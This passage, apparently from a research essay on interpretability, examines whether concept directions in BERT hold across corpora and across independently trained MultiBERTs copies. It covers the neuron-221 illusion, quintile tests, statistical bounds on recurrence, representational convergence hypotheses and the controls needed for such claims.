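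The AUC would show whether the turn affects how well the concept can be read. To test whether it also affects behaviour, one could fine-tune BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then reverse the subject's number along the old direction. If the old direction still works, the model should rate "The keys are on the table" as less acceptable and "The keys is on the table" as more acceptable, and the changes should be about as large as those produced with a newly fitted direction.

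## What it takes to show that a direction is global or universal

Using a direction to reverse the subject's number in a fine-tuned BERT would show that the direction still works on one kind of sentence. We would also need to test it on other kinds of text before calling it global, and in other copies of BERT before calling it universal. A claim that a direction is global can easily be wrong, because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a direction in BERT can seem to have a clear meaning in one corpus and a different, equally clear meaning in another.

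### Three meanings for neuron 221

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through the original BERT-base. The sentences came from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset (QNLI), a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. They represented each sentence by the last-layer hidden state of its CLS token. They use "neuron" to mean one of the 768 coordinates of this state, not a unit inside a feed-forward network.

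A common way to interpret a neuron is to read the sentences that activate it most. For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meanings of songs. In QNLI, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who had looked at only one corpus could have confidently misinterpreted the neuron.

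To see how common this is, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they had been chosen by a neuron, by a random direction or at random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
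| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions did as well as neurons, so a clear pattern in a direction's top sentences is not evidence that BERT uses that direction for anything in particular. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics:

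- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more sentences about mathematics.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region of the space where one corpus lies.
- A local concept has no direction. Sentences about mathematics form clusters, but there is no straight path along which they become steadily more common.

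Local concepts can make a random direction look meaningful. The sentences furthest along any direction often lie close together, and BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the top ten sentences tend to share a topic. The four corpora also occupy different regions of the embedding space, and a linear classifier can tell them apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along the same direction therefore come from a different cluster in each corpus.

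Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the similarities among a direction's top sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. The two distributions overlapped more for directions with a pattern than for those without one (0.026 against 0.010, p = 0.0004). This supports the explanation, but both overlaps are small on a scale where 1 means identical distributions, so clustering may be only part of the answer. The most isolated 1% of Quora questions supplied 48% of all top activations in that corpus, but the illusion persisted without them, so a few unusual sentences don't explain it.

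### The quintile test

To look for global directions, Bolukbasi and colleagues used all the sentences instead of only the top ten. For each neuron and corpus, the test works as follows:

1. Sort the sentences by the neuron's activation and divide them into five equal groups (quintiles).
2. Count how often a given token, such as "quick", occurs in each group.
3. Call the pair of neuron and token monotonic if the five counts rise, or fall, at every step.

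The analysis used the 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus, which gives about 703,000 pairs. Five counts can be ordered in 5! = 120 ways, two of them monotonic, so a random order passes with probability 2/120, or 1.7%. If the orders in four corpora are random and independent, the probability that all four pass is (1/60)⁴, or about 1 in 13 million.

That baseline is very easy to beat because it assumes that activation and token frequency are unrelated even within a corpus. A stricter baseline is the product of the rates observed in the four corpora (22.7% to 29.6% each). If the corpora were independent, all four would be monotonic 0.5% of the time.

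| Monotonic in | Observed | Random order | Corpora unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corpus (average) | 26.8% | 1.7% | – |
| All four | 1.9% | 0.000008% | 0.50% |
| All four, in the same direction | 1.6% | 0.000001% | 0.06% |

The last row matters most for a global concept, because a token has no constant relation to a neuron if it becomes more common along that neuron in novels but less common in questions. The observed rate is about 25 times the stricter baseline, so some directions in BERT evidently keep part of their meaning across corpora. However, only a small share of the relationships found in one corpus hold in all four.

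A monotonic pair can still reflect a weak relationship. With 200,000 sentences, each group has 40,000, so a token whose frequency rises evenly from 10% of sentences in the lowest group to 12% in the highest would usually count as monotonic. Sentence length could also produce monotonic pairs, because longer sentences contain more of almost every word. The tokens with the most monotonic neurons were the double quotation mark (125 neurons), "can" (120), "is" (99) and "are" (98). Along a direction for grammatical number, "is" should become more common as "are" becomes less common, but these totals don't show whether that happens.

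All this evidence comes from one trained model's last-layer CLS states, which are not reliable sentence summaries before fine-tuning. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined layers 2 and 7 only informally, but believe the illusion also occurs there. They recommend repeating the analysis on individual tokens and earlier layers.

Repeating the analysis on the MultiBERTs would be straightforward. A replication could compare the 1.9% rate and the number of monotonic neurons for each token across copies, because neither depends on the order of the coordinates. Neuron numbers are arbitrary in each copy, so finding a different meaning for neuron 221 in another copy would not count against the original finding.

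### Global and universal are independent claims

A direction can be global without being universal, or universal without being global, as these possible cases show:

| | Recurs in other copies | Exists in one copy only |
|---|---|---|
| Works on all text | Grammatical number, if reversing it upsets "is" and "are" in questions, news and novels in every copy | Brackets, if one copy marks them along a single direction in all text and the others have no such direction |
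| Works on one corpus | Song titles, if every copy has a direction that picks them out among Quora questions but not in other text | A quirk of one copy's Quora region, such as a direction that happens to separate song titles from film titles there |

The evidence for BERT covers the two claims unevenly. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested four corpora but only one model, while Hao and Linzen tested 25 copies but only on sentences built from one template. Neither varied text nor a large number of copies can make up for a lack of the other.

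A claim that a direction is universal also has to specify the kind of match. Even if refitting finds a matching direction in every copy of the model, there may be no alignment map that brings those directions together.

### How many copies are enough

Suppose that a feature recurs with probability p in a copy trained from a random seed. The probability of finding it in all of n copies is pⁿ. At 95% confidence, we can rule out any p for which this is below 0.05, so the lower bound is

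p = 0.05^(1/n).

When some copies lack the feature, the general version of this formula, called the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, gives the limit.

| Copies with the feature | Recurrence rate is above |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 24 of 25 | 82% |
| 25 of 25 | 89% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

If a feature appears in all five copies of a model, the number used in several seed studies, almost half of all training runs could still lack it. Even if it appeared in every MultiBERTs run, one training run in ten could lack it. Intermediate snapshots don't help, because the 140 that Sellam and colleagues released come from only five runs.

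The bound also assumes that we chose the feature before looking. If we discover a feature in one copy and then search for it in four others, only those four are tests, and the bound falls from 55% to 47%. If we search for many features at once, some can look universal by chance. Among 1,000 features that each recur in half of all runs, about 31 would appear in all five copies. Studies that search for universal neurons or SAE features face this problem, and checking the selected features in new copies would solve it.

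Comparisons between pairs of copies are not independent tests. Twenty-five copies form 300 pairs, and if all 300 matched, treating them as independent would give a lower bound of 99% on the match rate. But each copy belongs to 24 pairs, so one unusual copy could produce 24 mismatches. And if copy A closely matches B and B closely matches C, the match between A and C adds little evidence.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using disjoint pairs, in which each training run appears only once. They call agreement reliable if the lower 95% bound on the share of matching pairs is above 90%. The MultiBERTs provide only 12 disjoint pairs, so even if all 12 match, the bound is only 78%. Reaching 90% would take at least 29 pairs, or 58 training runs.

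All these bounds assume that each test result is certain. When a result depends on a sample of sentences, the analysis should resample both sentences and seeds, as the Multi-Bootstrap does.

### Why models might converge

Statistics can say how often a feature recurs, but not why. The best-known explanation is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It holds that neural networks trained on different data, and even on images instead of text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons:

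- Each additional task or example rules out some representations, so fewer remain that can do everything.
- Larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one.
- Training favours simple solutions, which narrows the choice among representations that fit the data equally well.

They also work out an idealised case. Suppose a model learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together or were paired at random. Under their assumptions, the dot product of the two representations at the optimum is

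f(a)·f(b) = log(P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))) + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and c is a constant. If "keys" and "are" occur together four times as often as chance predicts, for example, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.39. The right-hand side depends only on the data, apart from c. Two such models therefore have the same dot products once we subtract each model's average, which means that one model's representations are a rotation of the other's. Every concept direction would then have an aligned match. BERT learns by a different objective, so this result doesn't apply to it directly, but predicting masked words also rewards a model for learning which words occur together.

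The measured agreement is much weaker than in the ideal case. Huh and colleagues measured the fraction of an input's nearest neighbours that two models share. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. With ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, a formula from Gröger and colleagues gives a chance score of about 0.01, so 0.16 is clearly above chance.

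Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian, that models converge on which inputs are close to one another but not on the distances between them. If models converge only this far, that offers little support for universal directions. Shared neighbourhoods could preserve the clusters behind local concepts, but a direction is global only if the same shift has the same meaning in distant parts of the space.

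Shi and colleagues dispute the evidence for this narrower version. Gröger and colleagues took the highest similarity over all pairs of layers and then corrected for chance. Shi and colleagues show that this order can itself remove or reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 models, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance and used the original study's preprocessing, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four model families they tested, so they consider the question of global convergence open.

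### What theory says about two seeds

For copies of BERT, it matters more whether two training runs on the same data reach the same representation. Good performance alone doesn't guarantee this. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of weight matrices. We can multiply one layer's output by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the next layer, so almost all of the best solutions have different representations. But the random sampling of examples in stochastic gradient descent acts like a small penalty on large gradients. Ziyin and Chuang prove that the solutions with the smallest penalty all have the same representation, up to rotation and scaling.

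Other training procedures can preserve the differences between runs. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, which compress their input and reconstruct it. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite amount of data, and none of 500 did in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onwards.

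Ziyin and Chuang list weight decay among the things that break alignment between networks given differently transformed versions of the data. The MultiBERTs were all trained on the same text, which is closer to Shi and colleagues' experiment. Both results concern linear models, so neither establishes how weight decay affects alignment in BERT. When Shi and colleagues trained nonlinear image networks, several of their predictions failed. For example, with 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay.

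Models with many possible answers can also differ in how they arrange those answers in representation space. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* constructs pairs of classifiers that give nearly all the probability to the same answer but arrange the answers so differently that no linear map matches their representations. Similar mismatches appeared in experiments with image classifiers. In tests on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations, which fits the idea that greater capacity increases similarity.

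Training can also make models better and less alike at the same time. Fehlauer and colleagues found that Pythia models trained from different seeds diverged sharply while every model's predictions were improving. Among larger models, the seeds then became more alike again, while among the smallest they ended training about as far apart as they had started. The study compared output probabilities, not directions, but its results are evidence against the idea that models must become more alike as they improve.

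Convergence may also differ between concepts. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that a model represents an input X as

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η.

Z lists which attributes X has and is the same for every model. M gives each attribute's strength, and the columns of A are the attributes' directions. Both M and A can vary between models. η is noise from limited training data. In experiments with language models and text-embedding models, agreement was higher for frequent words, and the pattern suggested that noise is inversely proportional to the square root of frequency, so a word 100 times as rare would have ten times as much noise. If the same holds for copies of BERT, directions fitted to common words should recur more reliably than those fitted to rare ones.

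### What shared data and architecture leave open

The main objection to treating agreement between seeds as evidence of universality is that all 25 MultiBERTs have the same architecture, vocabulary, training objective and training text. For example, every model could have a direction for chapter headings because they were all trained on the same novels.

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on pairs of image and language models, varying the share of training examples the two models had in common and how much their tasks overlapped. In one case, both models were trained on the same images, but one learned to recognise shapes and the other digits. Greater overlap of either kind was associated with more similar representations, and the two together had the strongest effect.

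The role of architecture is less clear. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares four models and finds that their middle-layer CKA depended more on whether they read text in both directions, as BERT does, than on which company made them or what data they were trained on. A nearest-neighbour measure was inconclusive. For vision models, by contrast, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons with brains and behaviour often found data and objective more important than architecture.

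Shi and colleagues' measurements suggest how large the gap between the two kinds of agreement can be. As they increased the number of test inputs from 256 to 16,384, the median share of an input's ten nearest neighbours common to vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the share common to different seeds of Pythia-410M hardly changed. With more inputs, the nearest neighbours are closer, so matching them requires agreement on finer details. The seeds still agree at that level, while vision and language models agree mainly on coarser details. But the vision and language models differ in much more than their training text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared data.

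The MultiBERTs share the same architecture and training data, so agreement among them supports only the claim that a feature recurs when BERT-base is trained on this text from a new seed. A broader claim needs copies that differ in other ways, such as BERTs trained on separate halves of the corpus, or another architecture trained on the same text. But a feature that really is missing from some of the MultiBERTs must depend on the seed, so it can't be universal in any broader sense.

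### The controls a claim needs

Four controls would rule out the main ways in which a claim about a direction could be wrong. For grammatical number in the MultiBERTs, they could work as follows:

- **Random directions.** Apply every step of the analysis to random directions along which the hidden states vary about as much as they do along the number direction. If people can name these directions just as easily, or if they match as well between copies, the result is not specific to number.
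- **Held-out corpora.** Fit the direction on three kinds of text, such as questions, encyclopedia articles and novels, and test it on a fourth. Repeat this with each corpus left out in turn. A direction that fails on the missing corpus may still be a dataset-level one.
- **A noise ceiling.** Compare the agreement between copies with the agreement between two separate fits within each copy.
- **A causal test.** Reverse the direction in each copy and check whether BERT's choice between "is" and "are" reverses on the held-out text. Moving the hidden states equally far along random directions should have much less effect.

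Researchers should fix the thresholds before the experiment, as Shi and colleagues did for their main tests. If a copy counts as a success only when its direction passes on every held-out corpus, the bounds on recurrence apply to both claims at once. Success in all 25 copies would then show, with 95% confidence, that more than 89% of runs of this procedure produce a number direction that works across the kinds of text tested.
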